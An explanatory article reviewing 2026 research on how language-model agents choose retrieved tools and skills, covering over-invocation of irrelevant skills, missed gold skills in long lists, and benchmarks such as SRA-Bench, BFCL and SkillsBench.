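# Why language-model agents use retrieved tools and skills that do not fit the task

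## How agents are offered tools and skills, and how the choice can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads the request and the record of what has happened so far, writes its next action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompt, keeps the list of tools and skills the model may use, runs the actions, and returns the results.

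Much of what an agent can do comes from tools and skills that other people have written. The harness offers these to the model, and when there are too many to list, it searches a library for likely ones. Often none of the results suit the task, and many agents use one anyway. Researchers disagree about the main fault. Some blame the model for using whatever the search returns, some blame the search itself, and others think agents more often fail by ignoring skills that would have helped.

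### Tools and skills

A tool is a function the agent can call. The model sees a description of the tool's name, purpose and parameters. A weather tool, for instance, might take a location and a unit of temperature. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which these descriptions sit in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The model calls a tool by writing a short piece of code, usually in the data format JSON. The harness intercepts that code, runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes its reply to the user.

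A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into the model's context and then uses to do the work itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a common format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions. The article's example is a skill for PDF files. Claude already understood PDFs well but had trouble editing them, so the skill adds instructions for filling in forms and a script that extracts the form fields.

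A tool gives access to an operation, and a skill explains how and when to use operations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction. In practice the two overlap, since a skill can include code and an agent may load a skill by calling a file-reading tool. The word "invocation" covers both calling a tool and loading a skill.

### Why lists gave way to search

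The simplest harness shows the model every tool and skill it has. This works until the library outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes 58 tools from five workplace services that together take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The company has seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens. Models also choose less accurately from long lists. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude's accuracy in picking a tool drops markedly at 30 to 50 tools, though this range is best read as a vendor's rule of thumb.

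Skills partly address this through progressive disclosure. At the start, the model sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads the full SKILL.md and opens any files it points to as needed. In the PDF example, the agent reads the main file, follows a reference to a separate file about forms, and only then starts on the user's document. A skill can therefore hold a lot of material while adding almost nothing to the context of tasks that don't use it.

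But every skill still adds a line to the list. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, found that one pass over a list with 1,000 added skills took about 36,000 tokens, and they left out the full list with 10,000 added skills as infeasible. Average input per run rose from 485,000 tokens with no added skills to 1.95 million with 1,000, presumably because the harness sends the list again with each step. Public collections are far larger. Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, put one platform, SkillsMP, at more than a million skills in April 2026.

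So developers add a retriever, a search system that picks a short list of candidates from the library. Some retrievers match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and can match a request to a skill that shares no words with it. Developers can search tools the same way. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, either OpenAI's servers or the developer's own application can do the lookup, and the model can't use tools that the search did not load.

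### One request in three stages

Suppose a user asks an agent with a library of 20,000 skills to fill in a tax form saved as a PDF. Su and colleagues split what follows into retrieval, incorporation and application. In slightly simplified notation, with $q$ for the request and $C$ for the library:

$$K = R(q, C), \qquad S = I(q, K), \qquad A = F(q, S)$$

Retrieval returns the $k$ highest-ranked candidates. Here $k$ is five, and the candidates might be skills for filling in PDF forms, merging PDFs, summarizing tax law, handling invoices and working with spreadsheets. The agent sees each skill's name and description.

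Incorporation, $I$, is the step that determines which candidates, if any, enter the model's working context. Su and colleagues give two good reasons to leave the result, $S$, empty: the model can do the task alone, or no candidate is useful enough. Who makes this decision depends on the harness. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes the common default, in which the model decides whether to use a tool, though a developer can override it. Other harnesses skip the decision and paste the full text of the top result into the prompt.

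In application, $F$, the agent does the task and produces an answer $A$. It reads the form's fields, matches them to the user's details and writes in the values. Even with the right skill loaded, the agent can still enter the wrong figure in a field.

Now suppose the form is in an obscure format that no skill in the library covers. A search for an exact pattern may return nothing, but a retriever that ranks by similarity still returns the five nearest skills, however poor the match. (The embedding retriever in the experiments of Liu and colleagues returned five skills every time.) The five candidates have names and descriptions as tidy as before, and the length of the list doesn't show that the search has failed. Unless the system has a separate filter, the model has to detect the failure itself.

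### Four outcomes

For any one task, a relevant option is on offer or it isn't, and the agent invokes something or it doesn't.

| | Agent invokes something | Agent invokes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant option on offer | Correct, if it picks the relevant one | Under-loading (for a tool, a missed call) |
| No relevant option on offer | Over-invocation | Correct abstention |

The table only partly shows the case where an agent has the right skill on its short list but loads a distractor, an option that doesn't help with the task. The agent has then invoked something, but not the skill it needed. If the right skill is in the library but never reaches the short list, the agent had no chance to load it, so the miss is the retriever's error.

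Over-invocation and under-loading can occur in the same agent because they arise on different tasks. The agent might load a useless skill for one request and ignore a useful one for the next. Making it more reluctant to load skills in general would reduce over-invocation but increase under-loading. To reduce both, the agent has to get better at telling which tasks a skill would help with.

The table ignores a second distinction, between relevance and need. Relevance is whether a skill fits the task, and need is whether the model requires help with it. A skill that explains how to compute a standard medical score is relevant to a question about that score, but a model that knows the formula doesn't need it. A model asked about tomorrow's weather does need help, but a house-price tool can't provide it. Su and colleagues therefore look for two separate abilities. A relevance-aware agent loads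 skills more often when a relevant one is among the candidates. A need-aware agent loads them more often on tasks it fails without help than on tasks it can solve alone. Need varies from model to model, so a researcher has to run each model without skills first to find out which tasks it needs help with.

### Measuring the choice

Most experiments start from a gold skill, a skill that the benchmark's authors marked as right for the task. Some tasks have several. Here, $G$ is the set of gold skills, $K$ is the set of candidates, and $S$ is the set of skills the agent loaded.

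$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{loaded-skill recall} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Recall at $k$ grades the retriever: how much of what the task called for reached the short list? Loaded-skill recall applies the same test to what the agent opened. Precision is the share of opened skills that were gold. The loading rate is the share of tasks on which the agent loads at least one skill, right or wrong, and its complement is the zero-load rate. The measure of relevance-awareness is a difference between two loading rates:

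$$\Delta = P(\text{load} \mid \text{gold skill offered}) - P(\text{load} \mid \text{no gold skill offered})$$

An invented example shows how much these can differ. There are 100 tasks with one gold skill each, and a retriever puts the gold skill in the top five for 80 of them, so its recall at 5 is 80%. Two agents work from the same short lists, and each loads at most one skill per task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
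|---|---|---|
| Gold skill offered (80 tasks): loads it | 40 | 66 |
| Gold skill offered: loads a distractor | 20 | 6 |
| Gold skill offered: loads nothing | 20 | 8 |
| No gold skill offered (20 tasks): loads a distractor | 15 | 3 |
| No gold skill offered: loads nothing | 5 | 17 |
| Loading rate | 75% | 75% |
| Loaded-skill recall | 40% | 66% |
| Precision | 53% | 88% |
| Difference in loading rate ($\Delta$) | 0 points | 75 points |

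Both agents have the same overall loading rate, so that rate doesn't show how they differ. Agent A loads something on 60 of the 80 tasks where the gold skill is among those offered and on 15 of the 20 where it isn't, which is 75% either way. Whether it loads something therefore doesn't depend on whether the search succeeded. It over-invokes on 15 tasks, under-loads on 20, and picks a distractor over the gold skill on another 20. If a perfect retriever always offered the gold skill and Agent A still loaded it half the time, the number of tasks on which it loads the gold skill would rise only from 40 to 50.

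Testing for need-awareness means splitting the same 100 tasks by whether agent A's model can solve them unaided. Suppose it can solve 40. If the agent loads a skill on 30 of those 40 and on 45 of the other 60, the rate is again 75% in both groups, so the agent is neither need-aware nor relevance-aware.

In all of these measures, the benchmark's builders judged which skills count as "gold", and a skill outside that set can still help. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the few non-gold skills that agents loaded included near-duplicates, such as pdf-reader in place of pdf. Counting those as errors makes an agent look worse than it is.

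### What a wrong choice costs

An irrelevant skill gives the model instructions for some other job. The model may follow them, or may just have more to read. Su and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they put the full text of several irrelevant skills into the prompt alongside the right one, and they suggest overload and confusion between procedures as the reasons. The harm is confined to the model's context until the agent acts on it.

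An agent that calls an irrelevant tool still carries out that tool's action. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a refund when the only available tool transfers funds, so calling it moves money. The paper also lists milder results, such as delay and misleading output, and a mistaken call to a read-only lookup may do nothing worse. With a payment system or a database, though, the harm may be impossible to undo. Skills can carry the same risk, because some include scripts. Anthropic advises users to audit skills from less trusted sources, since a malicious one could direct Claude to take actions the user never intended.

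Under-loading is harder to notice. The agent relies on what its model already knows, which may be enough. If it isn't, the user sees a poor answer with no sign that the library contained a better procedure.

### How benchmarks came to include calling nothing

Early tests of function calling (another name for tool use) mostly gave the model a suitable function and checked whether it made the right call. According to the comparison in Ross and colleagues, the older benchmarks had no cases where every tool on offer was wrong. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) did much to change that. It was public by March 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* (2024). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), lists the ability to abstain among the things the benchmark evaluates.

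In BFCL's irrelevance category, none of the available functions suits the query. The model passes if it makes no call, whether it explains that nothing fits or replies in words. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 such items in the expert-written set and 884 in the user-contributed set. In one item, the user asks for the area of a triangle, and the function provided is for body mass index. In another, the user asks how many sides a hexagon has, and the function is for boiling points. In a third, the user asks about the current air quality in Los Angeles, and the function is for plant biomass. Any competent model can answer the hexagon question from memory, while the air-quality question requires live data that the function cannot supply. The model should make no call in either case, so a good score shows that it can hold back from calling a function but not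 whether it did so because the function was irrelevant or because it didn't need one.

Developers soon began training models to recognize when no available function fits. *APIGen* (2024), a system for generating function-calling data, added examples with no valid call because BFCL tested for them. *Hammer* (2024), a project on small models that run on a user's device, found that training on function selection made the models better at picking the right function but worse at recognizing when there wasn't one. To correct this, it added 7,500 examples with the correct function removed and an empty list as the answer.

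Later benchmarks looked more closely at what a model does when it doesn't call a tool. *FunctionChat-Bench* (2024), a test built on Korean dialogues, requires the model to just converse when a request needs no tool, and to explain that it cannot help when the needed tool is missing. Ross and colleagues objected that BFCL checks only whether a call occurs, and that its mismatched tools are often so unrelated to the question that they are easy to reject. Their benchmark offers tools from the same subject area as the question, and distinguishes a model that admits it cannot answer from one that makes up an answer.

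## The view that agents load what retrieval offers without judging it

An agent with a large library faces a harder choice than in BFCL, because it picks from a list that a search has already ranked as the best available. On one view, agents' main mistake is to load something from this list whether or not anything on it fits the task. Su and colleagues argued for this view in April 2026 with their benchmark, SRA-Bench.

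In the experiments behind this view, putting the gold skill straight into the prompt raised the accuracy of six open-weight models by 14 to 23 percentage points, so the skills were useful. A simple keyword search also placed at least one gold skill among its first 50 results on 4,520 of 5,400 tasks, or 84%. But most models loaded skills nearly as often when the search had failed as when it had succeeded, and no model was much more likely to load one for a task it couldn't do alone than for one it could. A better search would therefore offer these agents better skills without making the agents better at rejecting bad ones.

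### How SRA-Bench works

Su and colleagues took tasks from six existing datasets, which already label each task by the theorem, calculator, software library or other method it involves. They then wrote a gold skill for each label.

| Dataset | What the tasks involve | Tasks | Gold skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Applying a named theorem | 747 | 320 |
| LogicBench | Applying a rule of inference | 760 | 19 |
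| ToolQA | Answering questions with database and search tools | 1,430 | 14 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Working out a clinical score from a patient's notes | 1,100 | 55 |
| CHAMP | Competition mathematics | 223 | 89 |
| BigCodeBench | Writing Python functions | 1,140 | 139 |

Tasks in CHAMP and BigCodeBench can have several gold skills, and the others have one each.

A language model drafted each skill, and experts revised it. One skill covers the MELD Na score, which doctors use to rank patients waiting for a liver transplant. The draft had the right formulas, but the experts added two missing rules: patients on regular dialysis get a fixed creatinine value, and patients with a low initial score skip the adjustment for sodium. They also removed anything that gave away benchmark answers, so an agent that loads the skill still has to find the patient's values and do the calculation.

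Su and colleagues then mixed the 636 gold skills with 25,626 others from GitHub and similar public sources. Gold skills make up 2.4% of the resulting library of 26,262.

For each task in the loading experiments, the BM25 retriever returns 50 candidate skills, and the system prompt lists their names and one-line descriptions. To open a skill, the model writes a load command with the skill's number. The harness then inserts the skill's full text and the model continues, for up to ten rounds. The model can open several skills, one or none.

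### Loading with and without a relevant skill on offer

To test for relevance-awareness, Su and colleagues compared each model's loading rate on the 4,520 tasks whose 50 candidates included a gold skill with its rate on the 880 tasks whose candidates did not. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and two frontier models from spring 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

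| Model | Loading rate, gold skill offered | Loading rate, no gold skill offered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% | −4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 16.9% | +5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 14.3% | +7 |
| Llama-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% | +10 |
| Mistral-24B | 30.4% | 17.3% | +13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% | +33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% | +35 |

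Llama-8B fits the view best. It loaded a skill on nearly two-thirds of the tasks whose list held no gold skill. Llama-70B rarely loaded anything, but did so slightly more often when there was no gold skill. Su and colleagues call this behavior "skill-loading hallucination", meaning that the model loads one of the retrieved skills without first establishing that any of them is relevant. The name suggests a mental process, but the evidence is loading rates, which don't show what a model had concluded about the candidates.

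### Loading with and without a need for help

Su and colleagues tested need-awareness by comparing how often each model loaded skills on tasks it had solved without them and on tasks it had failed without them. They used only the 4,520 tasks with a gold skill on offer, so that a failed search couldn't affect the result.

Across all eight models, the loading rate was 36.9% both on tasks the models had solved alone and on tasks they had failed. They loaded a gold skill on 30.0% of the solved tasks and 30.5% of the failed ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap in the sensible direction, loading on 40.2% of the tasks it had failed and 34.4% of those it had solved. GLM-5.1, which had done well on relevance, loaded slightly more often on tasks it had solved.

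Llama-8B loaded a skill on 84.5% of solved tasks but only 69.4% of failed ones. Su and colleagues point out on the project's website that it should have been the other way around. Most of the gap probably comes from one dataset, ToolQA. Llama-8B loaded a skill on only 3% of ToolQA tasks, against about 97% of all the others. It also got most ToolQA tasks wrong, so they lower its loading rate on failed tasks. By a rough calculation from the published tables, this would produce a gap of about 13 points even if the model ignored need altogether. Ignoring need would still be a failure of need-awareness, but not a preference for loading skills on easy tasks.

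### Which skills the agents opened

Readers can also calculate from the published tables how often each agent loaded a gold skill and how often it loaded only distractors. Llama-8B loaded a gold skill on 59.7% of the 1,273 tasks it had solved alone and on 54.0% of the 3,247 it had failed, which is about 2,513 of the 4,520 tasks in total. The same arithmetic gives the other counts to within a few tasks, because the published percentages are rounded.

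| | Llama-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold skill offered: loaded it | 2,513 | 1,566 |
| Gold skill offered: loaded only other skills | 816 | 89 |
| Gold skill offered: loaded nothing | 1,191 | 2,865 |
| No gold skill offered: loaded something | 564 | 32 |
| No gold skill offered: loaded nothing | 316 | 848 |

Llama-8B loaded something on 3,893 tasks. On 1,380 of them, or 35%, nothing it opened was a gold skill. For GPT-5.4 the figure is 121 out of 1,687, or 7%. (These are counts of tasks, and an agent that opened a gold skill may have opened distractors as well.)

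GPT-5.4 left an available gold skill unread on 2,954 tasks, 65% of those where it could have loaded one, compared with 2,007 tasks, or 44%, for Llama-8B. But GPT-5.4 had solved 1,864 of those 2,954 tasks without any skill, so counting every unread gold skill as a mistake would overstate its errors.

The counts also make it hard to say that Llama-8B loads skills "without judging" them. When a gold skill was on offer and Llama-8B loaded anything, it opened a gold skill 75% of the time. One random pick from a list of 50 would find a single gold skill 2% of the time. Always taking the top search result would have found one on roughly 37% of the tasks with a gold skill on offer. Opening several skills may have helped Llama-8B. Still, it was plainly comparing the candidates with the task, although it seldom rejected them all.

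An agent can be good at picking the best of 50 skills and still fail to notice that the best one isn't good enough, because ranking options and rejecting them are different abilities. In *SkillBrowser* (2026), which reuses SRA-Bench's tasks and library, the search tool does part of the rejecting by abstaining when no skill meets an explicit requirement.

### How far "similar rates" holds

In their abstract, Su and colleagues write that current agents load skills at "similar rates" whether or not the search has found a gold skill. This is a fair description of Llama-8B and the two smaller Qwen models. It is less accurate for Mistral-24B, whose rate nearly doubles when a gold skill is available, and wrong for GPT-5.4, whose rate is ten times as high. In the body of the paper, they recognize that frontier models are much more selective. The website has a more accurate summary than the abstract,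 stating that most models can't tell whether a gold skill is available and only frontier models can.

The comparison pools six datasets with very different loading rates, so it can overstate or understate how much relevance affects loading. Llama-8B's ten-point gap may have nothing to do with relevance. Outside ToolQA, it loaded a skill almost every time, which left little room for it to load less often when the search had failed. A somewhat larger share of ToolQA tasks, where it loaded less often, among the 880 tasks without a gold skill would be enough to produce the whole gap. For Llama-8B, the paper's case is therefore probably stronger than the ten-point gap suggests.

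The mix of tasks can't fully explain GPT-5.4's 33 points. The model loaded skills on three-quarters of the medical tasks and almost none of the logic tasks, so a gold-absent group full of logic tasks would show a low rate even if the model judged nothing. But the paper's retrieval scores limit how many tasks each dataset can contribute to that group. Even under the mix most favorable to this explanation, GPT-5.4's usual rates would have produced more than 100 loads on the 880 tasks, whereas it made about 32. At least some of its restraint must come from noticing that nothing suitable was there.

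The part of the argument about relevance holds for most of the open models but not for the strongest models in the study. Those models date from spring 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what the best current agents do when retrieval returns an irrelevant list.

### Skills that help without being gold

Agents may still have loaded useful skills on some of the 880 tasks without a gold skill. ToolQA has two gold skills for each of seven databases or text collections, one for easy questions and one for hard ones. If an agent loads the hard flights skill for an easy flights question, that skill counts as non-gold but should describe the same database. Some public skills may also overlap with the gold ones, especially for popular Python libraries.

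Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*. They ran 199 SRA-Bench tasks on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, once with no skill, once with the gold skill and once with the highest-ranked non-gold skill. Accuracy was 81.4% with no skill, 83.4% with the gold skill and 78.4% with the non-gold one. The non-gold skill turned 12 right answers into wrong ones, and the totals imply that about six answers changed from wrong to right.

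These numbers are small, and the drop from 81.4% to 78.4% was not statistically significant. Still, if highly ranked non-gold skills were often useful substitutes, accuracy should have risen, so it seems reasonable to treat most loads of non-gold skills as unhelpful.

### What the prompt encourages

The agent's instructions favor loading a skill. The system prompt describes the library as a source of precise methods and adds that "these often contain critical details that general knowledge may miss." It explains how to load a skill but doesn't mention that the list might contain nothing suitable, or that the model should then proceed without one. A cooperative model might reasonably take this as advice to load something.

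The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models had the same loading instructions but their overall loading rates ranged from 11% to 72%. It could still raise every model's rate, perhaps some more than others. Su and colleagues don't report a version of the relevance test that explicitly told models to load nothing when nothing fit, so the results don't show whether the models couldn't reject the list or were following the prompt's encouragement to load.

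The loading procedure also affects the measured loading rate. Su and colleagues count a load only when the agent successfully loads a valid skill, so a model that tries to load one but gets the command wrong counts as having loaded nothing. Other harnesses implement loading differently, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out. A loading rate from SRA-Bench therefore depends on the benchmark's prompt and loading command as well as on the model.

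### What counts as needing a skill

Su and colleagues sampled a model's answers at a temperature of 0.7 to decide which tasks it could solve alone. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0.7 a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Chance can therefore determine whether a borderline task is classed as one the model can solve alone.

Luck matters especially on some tasks. About 71% of LogicBench questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options, so blind guessing would get roughly 43% right. Llama-8B got 54.6%, so many of the logic tasks it solved alone were probably guesses.

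Sorting tasks into the wrong group makes need-awareness look weaker than it is. Suppose an agent loads skills on 60% of the tasks it usually fails and 20% of those it usually solves, a gap of 40 points. If the two groups are the same size and a fifth of the tasks in each belong in the other, the measured rates become 52% and 28%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. This is a large distortion, but the gap is still well above zero. Sorting errors could therefore hide a modest ability in the eight models but are unlikely to hide a strong one.

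Results can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Guo and colleagues used that setting, but when they reran the 12 tasks in which a non-gold skill had apparently caused an error, only six of the errors recurred.

The skill also may not fix a task the model fails alone. Qwen3-235B answered 53.3% of tasks correctly without skills and 67.5% with the gold skill already in its prompt, a net gain equal to only about 30% of the tasks it had failed. An agent that could foresee which skills would not help would leave many of them unread, and this would count against it in the test.

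### When loading anyway makes sense

There is a more basic objection to the need test. The experimenter knows which tasks the model got right in an earlier run, but the agent has to decide before it knows whether its answer will be right. Let $p_0$ be its chance of success without the skill, $p_1$ its chance with the skill, and $c$ the cost of loading, expressed on the same scale. Loading is worthwhile when

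$$p_1 - p_0 > c$$

Loading a relevant skill that is quick to read can make sense even when the agent is already 90% likely to succeed. With the MELD Na skill, for example, a model that remembers the main formula may judge that it needs no help and still miss the rule about dialysis. Checking the procedure is sensible, just as it is for a doctor who looks up a familiar formula. An agent that does this would load skills on many tasks that it could have solved alone.

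In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra 160 logic and medical tasks, each with its own gold skill, and asked it whether to load the skill or abstain. It loaded the skill on 98.8% of the tasks, though it could solve 81.9% without one, which is a very poor result on need-awareness. Yet accuracy rose to 91.3%, while the model used roughly twice as many tokens per task. Loading nearly every time was a good policy unless tokens were scarce, because there was no way to tell in advance which tasks would benefit.

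Guo and colleagues also showed that a more selective policy could do equally well. For each skill, their controller used results from 12 earlier tasks, each run with and without the skill. It loaded skills on only 26.3% of the new tasks and reached the same 91.3%. The model couldn't get this information about results from reading the task and the skill, so some of what looks like poor judgment in the need test may be a lack of evidence.

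This defense doesn't apply to the relevance test. If a skill has nothing to do with the task, $p_1$ is no higher than $p_0$, and loading it has a downside and no expected benefit. The best defense of Llama-8B's 564 loads on tasks without a gold skill is that the model saw only names and one-line descriptions, so it may have opened some skills to check whether they fit. The counts don't show how often it then set the skill aside.

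Reading a skill that doesn't fit the task usually does little harm to the answer. In Guo and colleagues' test of non-gold skills, 169 of the 199 tasks had the same outcome as with no skill but used more resources. The exceptions can matter more in longer tasks. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) compares runs of software agents and attributes some of their failures and extra resource use to the skills they loaded.

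Agents can also do worse by loading too few skills. On 1,730 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed when working alone, the list of skills included a gold one, but GPT-5.4 never opened it on 1,090 of them. Loading non-gold skills affected only 121 tasks in the entire benchmark. Opening the gold skill would not have corrected the answer on all 1,090 tasks, but GPT-5.4 had far more to gain from opening relevant skills than from rejecting irrelevant ones.

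## The view that agents more often miss the skills they need

Liu and colleagues give a different account of what goes wrong, which fits GPT-5.4 leaving gold skills unread on SRA-Bench. In their experiments, agents with long lists of skills rarely loaded a wrong one. They increasingly loaded none, although the right skills were always on the list.

Agents opened 73.6% of the gold skills when the list had no irrelevant skills, but 27.4% when it had 1,000. The share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Yet when the same models picked skills from the list without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the gold ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents can recognize the skills they need but lose track of them while working.

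### Longer lists, fewer skills loaded

Liu and colleagues used 82 tasks from SkillsBench. An agent carries out each task on a Linux computer, for example simulating a car's cruise control or filling in a court form. Each task comes with its own files, an automatic checker, and one or more gold skills. Of the 82 tasks, 26 have a single gold skill and the rest have two to seven.

For each job, the researchers varied only the number of irrelevant skills, which they drew at random from more than 20,000 downloaded from a skill marketplace. The agent saw the whole list, with no search step, and could open any skill as it worked. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every job three times at each list length.

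| Irrelevant skills added | Gold skills loaded | Runs that loaded nothing | Jobs solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The agents rarely opened a bad skill in place of a good one. Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, they opened a non-gold skill in only 7.2% of runs, and about half of those runs involved a close substitute for a gold skill they had missed. Depending on the model, 76% to 89% of the skills they opened were gold. Recall also fell on jobs with a single gold skill, from 91.9% to 38.0%.

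A lack of need can't explain the fall either, because the jobs were the same at every list length. Whether the missed skills mattered is less clear. Skills did help the three open-weight models, which solved between 27% and 34% of the jobs with no skills and between 45% and 57% with only the gold skills on the list. But when Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the jobs, its recall dropped from 81.3% to 30.9% as the list grew, while the number of jobs it solved fell only from 24 to 23. Opus could evidently do without many of the skills it missed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also loaded far fewer gold skills as the list grew, though their recall fell less, to 49.3% and 43.0%.

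### Choosing skills without doing the job

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could spot the right skills in such a long list by giving them the task and the full list and asking only for the names of up to five useful skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, GLM-5 named 82.5% of the gold skills, although it had loaded only 20.9% when working as an agent. Kimi K2.5 named 80.7% and had loaded 40.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 named 58.4% and had loaded 21.5%.

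This is good evidence that the names and descriptions contain enough information, but recognition still got harder as the list grew. The models named 98.4% of the gold skills when there were no irrelevant ones, and that share fell by about 25 points. When the list was short, working agents loaded about three-quarters as many gold skills as the models could name. Had that ratio held, they would have loaded about 55% at 1,000 instead of 27.4%. By this rough estimate, harder recognition explains about 18 points of the 46-point fall in loading, and the other 28 come from having to choose skills while doing the job.

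Naming a skill also takes less work than opening it. In this harness, the agent normally replies with a batch of terminal commands. To load a skill, it must either print the skill's file in the terminal or send a reply containing only the load command. An agent might recognize a skill as relevant and still continue the task without loading it.

### What it is about the list

A long list of skills could hurt performance simply because of its length. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten jobs by replacing the text of every irrelevant entry with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. In a separate test, they left the list unchanged and told the agent to plan its use of skills before starting.

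| Condition | Gold skills loaded | Runs that loaded nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, text masked | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, agent told to plan first | 44.6% | 15.7% |

Masking brought back most of the loading, so length alone isn't the main cause. The descriptions seem to matter most: masking only these raised recall to 63.3%, while masking only the names raised it to 43.7%. (Those two figures come from a single run per model and job, so small differences mean little.)

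Liu and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that a working agent treats each description as a conditional instruction, "load this skill if such a situation arises", and that a thousand of these interfere with its task. A simpler explanation also fits. The few readable entries are easier to find when nearly all the others are rows of placeholders. The masking test rules out length as the cause, but it can't distinguish interference from the ordinary difficulty of finding a few useful lines among a thousand.

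The planning test better supports the idea that doing the job makes agents worse at choosing skills. Agents told to plan named 39.9% of the gold skills in their first replies. The same models named 70.6% on these jobs when they only had to choose skills, even though they saw nearly the same text. Some agents also failed to follow their own plans. On the cruise-control job, GLM-5 listed three skills to load, for control loops, vehicle motion and performance measures, but opened only the first.

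These misses occurred even though the standard prompt already tells the agent that it "MUST check if any skill matches the task BEFORE executing commands" and should use skills instead of writing its own solutions. The extra reminder got most agents to open a skill, but they still missed more than half of the gold skills. Liu and colleagues therefore favor shortening the list of skills in a separate step before the task begins.

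### What the misses cost

Missing a skill matters only if the agent then does the job worse. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, tried to measure this, also on SkillsBench. They tested two Anthropic models, the small Haiku 4.5 and the larger Sonnet 4.6, and kept only the 38 combinations of job and model in which every gold skill, on its own, raised the pass rate by at least four points.

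They sorted the runs into three groups: those that loaded nothing ($n$), those that loaded at least one distractor ($m$, for "mixed"), and those that loaded only gold skills ($o$). If $\pi$ is the share of runs in a group and $\rho$ is that group's pass rate, the overall pass rate is

$$p = \pi_n\rho_n + \pi_m\rho_m + \pi_o\rho_o$$

A star marks the same quantities when the library holds only gold skills, so that $\pi_m^\star = 0$. The drop in pass rate then splits exactly into two parts:

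$$p^\star - p = \underbrace{\pi_n^\star(\rho_n^\star - \rho_n) + \pi_o^\star(\rho_o^\star - \rho_o)}_{\text{context overhead}} + \underbrace{(\pi_n^\star - \pi_n)\rho_n + (\pi_o^\star - \pi_o)\rho_o - \pi_m\rho_m}_{\text{skill shadowing}}$$

Context overhead is the loss that occurs when agents make the same choice but do worse afterward, perhaps because they have more text to read. Skill shadowing is the loss that occurs when agents make different choices.

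With 202 skills in the library, the pass rate was 21 points lower than with gold skills alone. Shadowing accounted for 14 of those points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 26. Overhead accounted for the other 7, but its interval ran from −13 to 25, so it could be zero. The agents' choices had changed a great deal:

| Skills in the library | Loaded only gold skills | Loaded gold skills and distractors | Loaded only distractors | Loaded nothing |
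|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 52 | 80.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| 102 | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| 202 | 52.6% | 1.6% | 7.3% | 38.5% |

### Is "shadowing" the right word?

Song and Wei borrow the term from programming. If two variables share a name, one can hide the other, and the program reads the wrong value without warning. In one of their examples, the job involves counting coins in a Mario video. A skill called video-frame-extraction sounds closer to the request than the skills that help, and they report that the agent chose it in all 26 runs.

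Most of the shift in the table doesn't seem to fit the term "shadowing". A shadowed variable still returns something, but these agents mostly loaded nothing. A rough estimate from the published shares and pass rates attributes about 10 points of the drop to runs that moved from gold skills to no skills, and about 3 points to runs that moved to distractors. So missed skills account for roughly three-quarters of the "shadowing" effect. The term could still apply more loosely if the other descriptions discourage loading, as the masking test suggests, but Song and Wei didn't test that.

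Their average also combines two models that behaved very differently. As the library grew to 202 skills, the share of Haiku's runs that loaded nothing rose from 19.1% to 65.9%. Sonnet's rose only from 2.5% to 4.5%, but the share of its runs that included a distractor reached 14%. Haiku clearly missed skills, while Sonnet, the stronger model, more often picked a wrong one.

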